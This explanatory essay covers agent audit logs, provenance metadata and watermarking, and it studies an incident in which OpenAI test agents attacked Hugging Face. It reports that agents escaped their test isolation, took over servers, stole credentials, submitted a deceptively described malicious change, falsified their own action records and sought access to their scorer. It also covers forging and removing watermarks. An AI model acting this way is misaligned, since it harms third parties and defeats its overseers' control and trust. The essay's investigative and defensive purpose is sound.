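Three proposals from 2026 apply these methods to AI agents. Stone's September draft specifies the Agentic Integrity Verification Standard, a file format that packages the log of one agent session together with the means to check it. Kamimura's January draft sets requirements and leaves the formats to later standards for fields such as finance and medicine. In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) propose a way of running agents and test a prototype.

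| | AIVS | VAP | Proof of Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | each tool call, with its time and cost | each decision, who or what made it, its inputs and its context | permissions, decisions to allow or refuse, effects, and data for a rerun |
| How it protects the record | hash chain, with an optional signature | hash chain and Merkle roots, anchored outside | hash chain with signed entries |
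| What it assumes | honest logging software and a genuine public key | honest recording at the source | honest gateway and recorder, and no other route to an action |
| How it deals with omissions | only by detecting later deletions | by looking for gaps in the numbering | by requiring a record before each action |

The authors have an interest in seeing their proposals adopted. Stone works at SwarmSync.AI, which distributes the reference program for checking AIVS files, and Rhodes and Kang work at AlphaBitCore, Inc. Kamimura represents the VeritasChain Standards Organization.

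AIVS has a serious gap for a case like Ana's. Each entry's hash covers the entry number, session, type of action, tool, cost of the call, time and previous hash, but not the tool's inputs, outputs or errors. Stone left these out deliberately, so that software can shorten long outputs and remove passwords without breaking the chain. But the account number in Ana's payment is an input, so somebody could replace the thief's account with S's in the finished log and every hash would still match. The chain would protect only the record that the agent called the bank tool at a certain time. A salted hash of the full input, like the ones in AP2's mandates, would have allowed redaction while still exposing this change.

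The draft also claims that the chain reveals tampering even without a signature, but this is true only if the reader already has the original hash from another source. Computing the hashes requires no secret, so anyone who edits an unsigned file can recompute them all.

Signed files are also vulnerable if a program follows the draft's verification steps literally. One procedure checks the hashes of the entries. Another checks the signature on the "chain hash", a single hash that is supposed to cover all the entries. Neither recomputes the chain hash from the entries, so a forger could put new entries beside an old signature and pass both checks. It would be easy to add a step that recomputes the chain hash and compares it with the signed one, and the reference program may already do this.

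Each AIVS file also contains its own checking program. This is convenient, but a dishonest sender could include a program that always reports success, so Ana would be safer using a separate copy of the checker. She would also need to confirm whose public key was in the file, since Stone acknowledges that the format doesn't establish this. The agent supplies the times in the log, so they are unverified unless an outside timestamping service confirms them.

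Kamimura's requirements would cover the account number, because they include recording which data informed each decision. They also include a way to connect inputs to their sources, which matters when the invoice comes from another company. For records that must last decades, Kamimura suggests considering signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. But the draft specifies no data format or interface, so there is nothing to test yet. The January version expired on 12 July.

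### Recording an action before it happens

Proof of Execution tries to prevent omissions by requiring each action to be logged before it happens. It treats the agent's planner as untrusted and separates it from three other components: a gateway that allows or refuses each action, an "effector" that carries out the allowed ones, and a recorder that keeps the log. Only the effector has the credentials to change anything, and it must get a signed acknowledgement from the recorder before it acts. In Ana's case, the effector would be the bank tool. If these conditions hold and nobody can forge the acknowledgement, every payment has an earlier entry in the log.

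Rhodes and Kang describe a run as three objects, (C, T, R). The contract C states who the principal is, what the agent may do and for how long. T is the record of events. R contains what someone would need to rerun the agent, including hashes of its model and memory, the random seeds and the inputs it received. A run is valid if

PoE(C, T, R) = 1, which holds exactly when WF ∧ I₁ ∧ I₂ ∧ I₃ ∧ I₄ ∧ I₅ₐ

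The sign ∧ means "and". The conditions are:

- WF (well-formed): the entries have the right format, refer to a known contract and form a consistent order.
- I₁: the run starts with a signed permission under a contract that is in force, and every action with an effect follows from it.
- I₂: the gateway approved each such action beforehand, and the approval covers that kind of action.
- I₃: nothing that follows from a refused action has any effect.
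- I₄: each entry contains the hash of the one before it and a valid signature from the recorder.
- I₅ₐ: the hash of the rerun data in each entry matches R.

A program can check all of these from the record, but it can't see what actually happened. Rhodes and Kang therefore bound the chance that an attacker gets a run accepted as valid when it breaks one of their guarantees, such as that no action took place without permission:

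chance ≤ negligible cryptographic terms + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

Here ε_tc is the chance that an effect was not recorded, ε_dep the chance that the agent used an undeclared input, and ε_clock the chance that the recorder's clock went backwards. Rhodes and Kang give no values for these. The theorem is useful mainly as a list of the failures an operator has to prevent by other means.

The design also assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway's or the recorder's signing keys. If Ana's operator runs both, it can sign any record. The design therefore protects an honest company from its own agent better than it protects Ana from a dishonest company. An independent recorder would help. The bank could also refuse any payment request that arrived without a receipt from a log outside the operator's control. The operator would then have to log a payment to make it, but could still leave the reading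 of the invoice out of the log.

Rhodes and Kang tested their prototype on one desktop computer, with 1,000 trials for each measurement. It added about 2.7 milliseconds to a run, both for a single action (from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds) and for 50 parallel actions (from 61.2 to 63.9 milliseconds). This delay is tiny compared with the time a language model takes to answer. A standard record of eight events took up 1.1 KB after compression, but the captured inputs could add 10 to 100 times as much for an agent that reads long documents.

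They also tried bypassing the gateway and replacing, reordering or deleting entries, with 10,000 trials for each class of attack. The checker rejected every altered record and accepted every unaltered one. The design guarantees this if the attacker can't sign new entries, and Rhodes and Kang say the results confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but not that it is secure. They didn't test an attacker who had a signing key.

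An exact rerun is harder to guarantee, because the proof ignores the rounding differences that also complicate token replay. A rerun could reuse the model's recorded answers, but then it wouldn't test whether the model had produced them.

If Ana's contract allows any payee, a valid run can still pay the thief. Rhodes and Kang accept this and treat the choice of contract as a separate problem.

### The IETF's work on shared audit records

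In May 2026, Kühlewind, also acting for Birkholz and Microsoft's Pam Dingle, asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability). They proposed reusing OAuth, SCITT and remote attestation where possible. The main new work would be a common data model for audit records and a way to carry the shared context in web requests and perhaps tokens.

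The status of Kühlewind's request changed to "declined" on 6 July, and the linked public history includes no reason. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a new version of their architecture in September. Under it, a group of companies could use attestation, a transparency log, both or neither, depending on how strong the evidence needs to be. Agents could also send their records to each other's stores over their existing connection. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that this requires more trust than an independent store, because the company that runs an agent would also run its store.

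The AUDIT session took place in November, at IETF 127 in San Francisco. The agenda set aside 90 minutes, including half an hour to discuss the scope and charter, and ruled out presentations of particular solutions. It's still unclear whether the session led to a working group.

Privacy could be an obstacle, because a shared identifier would make it easier to link a person's activities. Flanagan, writing after the meeting, argues that no single party to a transaction necessarily needs all the information in such a trail, and that designers should consider who could piece it together. A log that holds only hashes would reveal less, but an auditor would still need the original records to check against the hashes.

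### What EU law requires

Stone and Kamimura both cite the EU's AI Act as a reason for better logs. The Act's three articles on logging apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit.

Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. In practice, the provider is responsible for this, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other EU or national laws can set a different period.

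Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, the date Kamimura gives, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them shortly before then. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

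None of the three articles requires a tamper-evident log. Kamimura lists tamper-evident storage as a requirement of Article 12, but Article 12 doesn't mention it. Stone claims that AIVS satisfies the "content requirements" of Article 19, but that article is about keeping logs, while Article 12 covers what they should record. The Act's cybersecurity rules, in Article 15, require high-risk systems to resist interference by unauthorised outsiders, but they wouldn't stop an operator from rewriting its own log.

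Ana's agent probably isn't high-risk, because paying invoices isn't on the Act's list. If her bank is in the EU, payment law is more likely to help her. Under Article 72 of the payment services directive, PSD2, a bank whose customer denies authorising a payment must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. Under the same article, the bank's record of how the customer's payment instrument was used isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment.

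## Signed metadata and watermarks in the output

An agent's letters, files and code can reach people who have no access to any log. Suppose Ana's agent pays invoice 17, writes a letter to supplier S and attaches an image of the payment confirmation. S could check where the letter and image came from more easily if the evidence came with them. The software could attach signed metadata to the image. The model could also watermark the letter with a statistical pattern that a detector with the right key can find.

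### A signed record attached to a file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the main open standard for signed metadata. Cameras, photo editors and AI services use it under the name Content Credentials. The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, calls each record a manifest. The software that made Ana's image could create one as follows:

1. It hashes the image data and puts the hash in an assertion, which is a single statement about the file. This "hard binding" fails if anyone later changes the image.
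2. It adds an assertion about what happened. C2PA requires every standard manifest to state whether the software created the file or opened an existing one. For new content, the manifest also gives the type of source, such as a generative AI model.
3. It lists the hashes of all the assertions in a claim, which also names the software.
4. It signs the claim and includes a certificate that identifies the signer. An outside service can add a timestamp.

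For assertions a₁ to aₙ, the signature is roughly

s = Sign(signer's key, software name, H(a₁), …, H(aₙ))

A checking program verifies the signature and the time, looks up whether the certificate has been revoked, and recomputes the hashes. Because the claim depends on the image's hash, nobody can move a valid manifest to a different image.

If S's bookkeeper crops the image, an editing program that supports C2PA creates a new manifest and lists the original image as an "ingredient", along with its manifest. The checker can follow these links back to the first version. C2PA also allows an "update manifest" when only the metadata changes, such as when somebody removes a private detail. The new claim then lists the removed assertion.

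A claim can also separate assertions the signing software created from those it gathered elsewhere, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification*. This distinction matters when an agent supplies a statement such as "Ana approved this", because the software's signature on a manifest containing it shows only that the software received the statement.

A valid manifest can also be wrong about the content. In September 2025, a photographer showed that the multiple-exposure mode on Nikon's Z6III could make the camera put a cryptographically correct signature on a picture it hadn't taken. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued, which also affected photographers who had used their cameras honestly.

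### Text, agents and lost metadata

Plain text has no obvious place for a manifest. C2PA suggests keeping the manifest in a separate repository for formats that can't contain one. Recent versions of the standard also allow it to be encoded in the text as invisible Unicode characters. The characters survive ordinary copying, but a program that cleans up text may delete them. Even if they remain, correcting one comma means the text no longer matches the hash in the manifest.

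Anthropic attaches Content Credentials to the images and other supported files that Claude produces, but uses a watermark for text. The signed note in the credentials records that Claude made or processed the file, but doesn't identify the user. If the thief had used Claude to produce a fake invoice as an image, Ana could learn from the note that Claude was involved, but not who had asked for the invoice.

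Help Net Security's *Digimarc adds provenance, audit, and verification controls for AI agent workflows* describes a server that creates and checks C2PA records for agents through MCP. Digimarc says the server signs a file only if the agent's identity, the file's integrity and the time of the request meet set rules. The company was still working with early partners and gave no test results. Such a record could help S confirm which agent produced the image, but it would cover the bank transfer only if some program also recorded the transfer in a signed file.

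A screenshot, a format conversion or an ordinary save can accidentally remove metadata. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it did so in the description. The test shows that viewers may not see a credential even when the uploaded file has one, though a single video can't establish how often platforms remove metadata.

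### Marking text by choosing among words

A watermark survives copying because it is part of the wording. In the green-list scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software marks text like this:

1. Before each token, it uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
2. It adds a fixed amount to the model's score for every green token.
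3. The model chooses the next token as usual, and so picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would.

A detector with the same key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. Let T be the number of tokens, G the number that are green and γ the share that would be green by chance. The test score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of extra green tokens, and the denominator is the typical random variation in that number. Suppose half of each vocabulary is green, so γ = 0.5, and a letter of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones:

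z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts of that length would contain so many. If a message of 25 tokens contains 16 green ones, the share is almost the same, but

z = (16 − 12.5) / √6.25 = 1.4

About one in nine unmarked messages would reach that count by chance.

If the green share stays at 65%, z = 0.3√T, so it takes about 178 tokens to reach z = 4. Ana's payment request might have 50 tokens, which would give z ≈ 2.1. The actual score would probably be lower, because the model can't favour green tokens where it has to copy the account number and follow the bank tool's format.

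Other evidence also suggests that watermarks need a few hundred tokens. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) tests detection on short passages, but the shortest has 300 tokens. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, says in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) that watermarks reduce quality only in very short texts. The threshold, which the drafters discussed with major providers, is 200 tokens.

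### SynthID-Text

Green lists change the model's probabilities, which can slightly reduce writing quality. Other schemes change only the source of the randomness. Token replay also relies on knowing the source of the randomness, but it requires a copy of the model, whereas a watermark detector needs only the text and the key.

Google has used one such scheme, SynthID-Text, in Gemini since 2024. At each step, the software draws several candidate tokens using the model's usual probabilities. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate a pseudorandom score. The candidates compete in pairs over several rounds, with the higher score winning, and the final winner becomes the next token. The detector recalculates the scores and averages them.

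In a simple version with one round and two candidates, each token scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, so unmarked text averages 0.5. If the two candidates always differ, the winner scores 0 only when both do, so marked text averages 0.75. But the contest has no effect when both candidates are the same token, as they would be at nearly every digit of an account number.

Google compared user ratings for watermarked and unwatermarked answers in a live test of nearly 20 million Gemini responses. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the test found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and human raters in a separate controlled study saw no difference in quality. Neither result shows how reliably a detector could trace one short message.

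In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use a version of SynthID-Text in new Claude models. By December it had extended the watermark to many older models, which are listed in its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The watermark applies to text from the API and Claude Code, so it covers many agents. But on six older models, it may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or related settings.

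In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open models. On prose, the watermark affected quality no more than changing the random seed did. On code, correctness fell by about three percentage points for one model, and the effect on the other was too small to measure. The detector did little better than chance on code from either model. Anthropic also says that code carries less of the watermark, because changing a token can break a program.

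These tests can't show how well Claude's watermark works, since outsiders don't know its settings or how Anthropic calibrates the detector. The detector is available in private preview to regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organisations. Ana would probably have to ask one of them to test a letter for her.

A positive result would also leave her with several explanations. Claude might have written the letter, edited a person's draft or translated it. A translation carries a full watermark because Claude chooses every word. If S had used Claude to translate an honest invoice, the invoice could be marked just like a fake one Claude wrote from scratch.

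Anthropic says the watermark contains nothing that identifies a user or organisation. A provider could make text traceable by giving each customer a different key and checking which key matched. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company could tell whether it was doing this. Individual keys would help an investigator find the operator of Ana's agent, but they would also let the provider trace texts that its customers meant to publish anonymously.

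### Marks in an agent's choice of actions

Some researchers place the watermark in an agent's choice of actions instead of its wording. An agent processing an invoice might read the file, check the supplier's record or ask someone a question. When several next steps are reasonable, a secret key can influence which one the agent takes. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, cite a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms in which 82.8% showed outsiders only the final actions. Outsiders couldn't check a watermark in the agent's hidden reasoning on those platforms.

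*Agent Guide* (2025) applies the green-list idea to an agent's actions. At each round, it raises the probability of some actions and later tests whether the agent chose them unusually often. Changing the probabilities can lead the agent to choose worse actions, and in a long task each poor choice affects what it can do next.

AgentMark avoids this by keeping the probabilities the same. It asks the model how likely it is to choose each action. Suppose the answers are 0.5 for reading the file, 0.3 for checking the supplier and 0.2 for asking Ana. AgentMark divides these into groups of equally likely options:

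| Group | Chance of using the group | Chance of each action within it |
|---|---|---|
| read | 0.2 | 1 |
| read, check | 0.2 | 1/2 |
| read, check, ask | 0.6 | 1/3 |

The total probability of reading the file is still 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the probabilities of the other two actions are also unchanged. The key determines the group, and a hidden identifier helps determine the choice within it. A verifier with the key and the same probabilities can recover the identifier from the actions.

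Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMark*, compared this with a method that favours certain actions, in simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and tool-use tasks (ToolBench):

| Tasks completed | No watermark | Favoured actions | AgentMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar settings | 89.5% | 78.8% | 89.3% |
| ALFWorld, new settings | 96.8% | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| ToolBench | 59.9% | 58.5% | 59.7% |

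AgentMark had almost no effect on task success, but each task could hold only a small part of an identifier. On ToolBench, AgentMark embedded an average of 4.93 bits per task. Each bit gives one equation about the identifier. With k more equations than the identifier has bits, a wrong key passes with probability of about 2⁻ᵏ. A 128-bit identifier with eight extra equations would need 136 bits, or about 28 ToolBench tasks. A shorter identifier would need fewer tasks, but a single payment would still hold too few bits.

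The verifier also needs a record of the situation at each step and the probabilities the model gave. When Huang and colleagues reworded each situation's description without changing its meaning, the verifier recovered the right bits at only 17% of steps. So even someone who distrusts Ana's operator would have to rely on the operator's log to read the mark.

An and colleagues' system, SeqWM, needs less of the record. It uses the last three actions, together with the key, to choose eight overlapping sets of favoured next actions. If P(b) is the original probability of action b, and s(b) is the number of sets that contain it, the new probability is proportional to

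P(b) × exp(β × s(b) / 8)

With the default strength of β = 2, an action in all eight sets gets about 7.4 times the weight of an equally likely action in none of them. The detector checks each action against the three before it, so deleting an action affects at most four checks. In *Agent Guide*, the favoured actions depend on the step number, so one deletion misaligns every later step.

To measure significance, the detector repeats the test with 1,000 wrong keys and counts how many score at least as high as the real one. In tests with three small models on three benchmarks, it detected SeqWM at p = 0.001 in eight of the nine combinations and at p = 0.010 in the other. Behaviour marked with *Agent Guide* or AgentMark mostly looked like unmarked behaviour, although the comparison didn't use AgentMark's own decoding method.

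SeqWM's effect on an agent's work is less clear. An and colleagues say that it preserves usefulness, but they report no task success rates. Their setup also raises every action's probability to at least 0.2 before applying the bias. If an agent had a 99% chance of checking the supplier and a 1% chance of paying immediately, this step alone would raise the chance of immediate payment to about 17%, which seems unacceptable for an agent that handles money.

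SeqWM also leaves the first three actions unmarked because it has no history to use. If each task starts a new history, an agent that reads an invoice, checks a supplier and pays would have none of its actions marked. On a longer task, an agent hijacked by prompt injection would still watermark its actions with the same key, so the steps leading to a payment to the thief could look as authentic as those leading to a payment to S.

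Most of these methods are designed to show that somebody has copied or resold an agent. *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* (2026), for example, puts an ownership mark in the choice between near-equivalent agents for a subtask. In *LoRo-Mark*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), the agent performs a marked series of actions only when the owner sends a request with a secret authentication code hidden in details such as a date or budget. This avoids any effect on normal work, but it also means Ana's payment would carry no mark.

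### Removing and forging marks

Light editing leaves much of a text watermark intact, but paraphrasing and translation can make it undetectable. Nemecek and colleagues mention a tool for removing Claude's watermark that got more than 10,000 stars on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. People can also avoid watermarks by using an open model that doesn't add them.

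A missing mark doesn't show who or what wrote a text. The text may be too short for a mark to be detected, or it may come from an unmarked model or one whose detector the investigator can't use. Each provider has its own key, so a negative result from Anthropic doesn't rule out Gemini. Metadata can also be lost by accident, and so can the log entries needed to detect a mark in an agent's actions.

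Watermarks can also be forged. An and colleagues describe research in which attackers learn enough about a watermark from marked text to imitate it without the key. In other work, a model trained on marked text reproduced the watermark in its own output. Such a model could write text that a detector wrongly attributes to the original provider.

An attacker may not need to imitate the watermark's pattern. A watermark that survives light editing also survives a change of account number, so someone could take a genuine letter from Ana's agent and replace S's account number with the thief's. The detector would still find the watermark, whereas a check of a digital signature or C2PA hash would fail. Resistance to editing makes a watermark useful for labelling but poor evidence of exactly what the model wrote.

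The detection key creates another weakness. In the text schemes above, anyone who has the key can generate marked text as well as detect it, so the provider can't publish it as a signer publishes a public key. A court would have to trust the provider's detector and its control of the key, which is awkward when the provider is a party to the dispute.

Forgery and accidental matches matter more when people use a mark to assign responsibility than when they use it to label AI content. A forged watermark on a website can mislabel a text, but if a court treats the mark as evidence that Ana's agent sent a fraudulent letter, a forger can make her or the operator take the blame. A detector with a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would also wrongly flag about 100 of every million unmarked letters it scanned. A mark can justify asking the provider for records, but it shouldn't decide the case on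 its own.

### Laws on marking AI content

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Weil, Gotshal & Manges' *Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists exceptions for systems that help with editing or don't substantially change the user's material. Systems already on the market had a transition period, and Garina's *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (June 2026) gave 2 December 2026 as its proposed end date.

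Organisations that use AI have narrower duties. They must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text they publish to inform people on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This duty wouldn't apply to Ana's letter to S, which is private business correspondence, but the model's provider would still have to mark the text.

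A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice On Marking And Labelling*, the code calls for at least two layers of marking where necessary, such as metadata and a watermark, because no single technique is good enough. Providers also have to offer a way to detect the marks. About 190 organisations had signed the code by August, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* reports that the European Commission found the code adequate on 8 July, but that signing it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

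Uuk reports that, according to the Commission, the transparency rules also cover agents that interact with people or generate content. The agent's letter is clearly generated content, but a bank transfer probably isn't, so the marking duty may not cover the most harmful thing the agent did.

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its start date to 2 August 2026. China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025, along with a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025. Otsuka and colleagues list this standard among the rules that an agent operating internationally may face. China requires visible labels in many cases, as well as hidden ones in a file's metadata.

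| Law | Content that providers must mark | What the hidden mark has to convey |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | audio, images, video and text | that AI generated or altered the content |
| California, SB 942 | images, video and audio | the provider, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier |
| China's labelling measures | text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes | that AI generated the content, the provider's name or code, and a content number |

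The Californian and Chinese marks could help an investigator find the provider and perhaps match a file to the provider's records. None of the three laws requires the mark to show who asked for the content or whether that person was authorised to. California's law forbids the provider's public detection tool from revealing personal provenance data. This protects users' privacy, but it also means S couldn't use the tool to connect a file to Ana.

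## Reconstructing who acted and why after an incident

Attackers don't usually attach signed metadata to what they send, so their victims have to reconstruct what happened from the remaining evidence. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is a good test of how much can be reconstructed. Hugging Face published an account, as did OpenAI, which ran the agents responsible, and outside researchers read many of the agents' transcripts.

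### What Hugging Face found on its own

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described a break-in carried out from start to finish by a system of AI agents. The software running the agents appeared to be based on a security research tool, but the company couldn't identify who was operating it. The company also didn't know which model the agents used, or whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards.

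Hugging Face knew much more about what the agents had done. It had AI models go through a log of more than 17,000 events to build a timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally expect. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

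*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a fuller timeline that Hugging Face later published. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour. The agents ran the attack from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that they had taken over from a customer of another cloud company. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' own logs from that sandbox. It reconstructed the actions from these logs, matching them to specific commands and comparing them with its own platform's logs.

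The comparison makes the timeline more convincing, because an attacker would have had to falsify both sets of records consistently. But Hugging Face was lucky that the agents hadn't deleted their logs from the sandbox. Otherwise, it would have had to rely on its own records, which covered only what happened on its systems. The later timeline also isn't fully independent of OpenAI, which contributed to it after the two companies connected their investigations.

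### The evidence that led to OpenAI

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. Either way, OpenAI didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible. It found out like this:

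1. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory, an internal server from which OpenAI's test agents installed software. Nothing yet connected this with Hugging Face.
2. OpenAI's investigators found that the agents had been keeping files in an account at an outside storage service, which the report calls Organization 1.
3. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face about them.
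4. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own break-in.
5. Hugging Face also said that the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account had come up in its investigation.

OpenAI (2026) announced the connection publicly on 21 July.

The matching credentials were not conclusive, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, where an unrelated attacker could also have found them. OpenAI's report says only that, given the match, both companies might have been investigating the same incident. The server name and the storage account would be much harder to explain as coincidences.

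The link depended on ordinary identifiers that appeared in both companies' records, and on the two companies talking to each other. None of these clues was cryptographic proof of origin. Hugging Face may have had the server's name for some time without realising whose server it was.

OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. On 27 June an alert led its staff to agents using Artifactory as an improvised message board during a security test. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. In early July agents overloaded the server, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI wiped the server's messages, fixed the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July. Its staff could connect activity on their own network to a particular test fairly quickly, but they didn't see how far the agents might go.

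Until early July, many of OpenAI's research jobs used the same Artifactory credential, so the credential alone didn't show which agent had made a request. Otsuka and colleagues found the same weakness in companies that run their agents on shared access keys.

### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings.

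| What they had | What they lacked |
|---|---|
| about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning | direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board | the ability to query the main model involved |
| conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | activity after 13 July, which was outside their remit |
| free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for analysis, worth about $400,000 | freedom to publish anything OpenAI considered non-public |

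They took no other payment. OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. About 1,200, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged messages through Artifactory, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

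Since OpenAI supplied the transcripts, the investigators had to consider whether any were missing. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, and that the transcripts contained slightly over 90% of it. This is a good check against accidental gaps but a weaker one against deliberate removal, because OpenAI supplied both sets of records and could have removed the same events from each.

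Agents might also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, since they had already gained administrator access to the server. Wijk and colleagues think significant changes are unlikely but can't rule them out. If OpenAI had kept the messages in a tamper-evident log and stored the log's heads elsewhere, it could have checked whether anyone had altered the earlier messages.

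Agents had also falsified parts of the record of their own actions in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they say more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different copies of the logs.

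### Using a model to investigate a model

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators could check only part of it, and they urge caution.

The most basic problem is that analysis agents make mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators didn't notice the missing data for some time, and they expect other mistakes remain.

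Bias is also a concern, because the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

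GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so the investigators were asking a model to report on copies of itself. They found no case in which it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. Hugging Face avoided this conflict by using GLM-5.2, although a model from another developer can still misread a transcript or make other mistakes.

Wijk and colleagues believe that competent human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but they couldn't have read that much material in six days. A few of the most important transcripts would probably be worth reading by hand, particularly if somebody needed to establish what one agent had done.

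### Agents taking orders from other agents

No person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions allowed them to use only a specified flaw in the software they were testing. Some were also following instructions from other agents, which makes it harder to say on whose authority they acted.

One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent hundreds of assignments through the message board, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. The investigators picked 30 transcripts at random and found that nine of the agents had received work from PHASEONE[big], directly or through others. This was a delegation chain in the sense that each agent could say who had asked it to act. But PHASEONE[big] had no authority to attack anything, so it could not authorise other agents to do so.

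The agents also had trouble confirming who had sent a message. Anyone on the board could use any name, and one agent accidentally posted as another. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published public keys, and the investigators counted 429 signed messages. But no trusted party had connected the keys to particular agents, so a valid signature didn't show which agent had written a message. One agent ran a script because the message was signed, apparently without checking the signature. The investigators therefore traced messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them.

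It's also unclear what responsibility OpenAI has for an attack that it caused but didn't request. Schneier asks why nobody is prosecuting the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on computer intrusion. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that also escaped its creator's control. Determining OpenAI's responsibility required tracing the attack to its agents, but a court would also have to consider what its staff knew and intended.

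### Competing accounts of the motive

Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test, and OpenAI gave the same explanation in July. Wijk and colleagues agree that many agents were looking for solutions, but think the main aim was to learn about the scorer, the program that marked the test.

Their explanation depends on a mistake in the agents' reasoning. The agents had already found a way to work out the answers they had to submit. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer didn't make this check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

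To study motives, the investigators had an analysis agent label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new recruits. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive found in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
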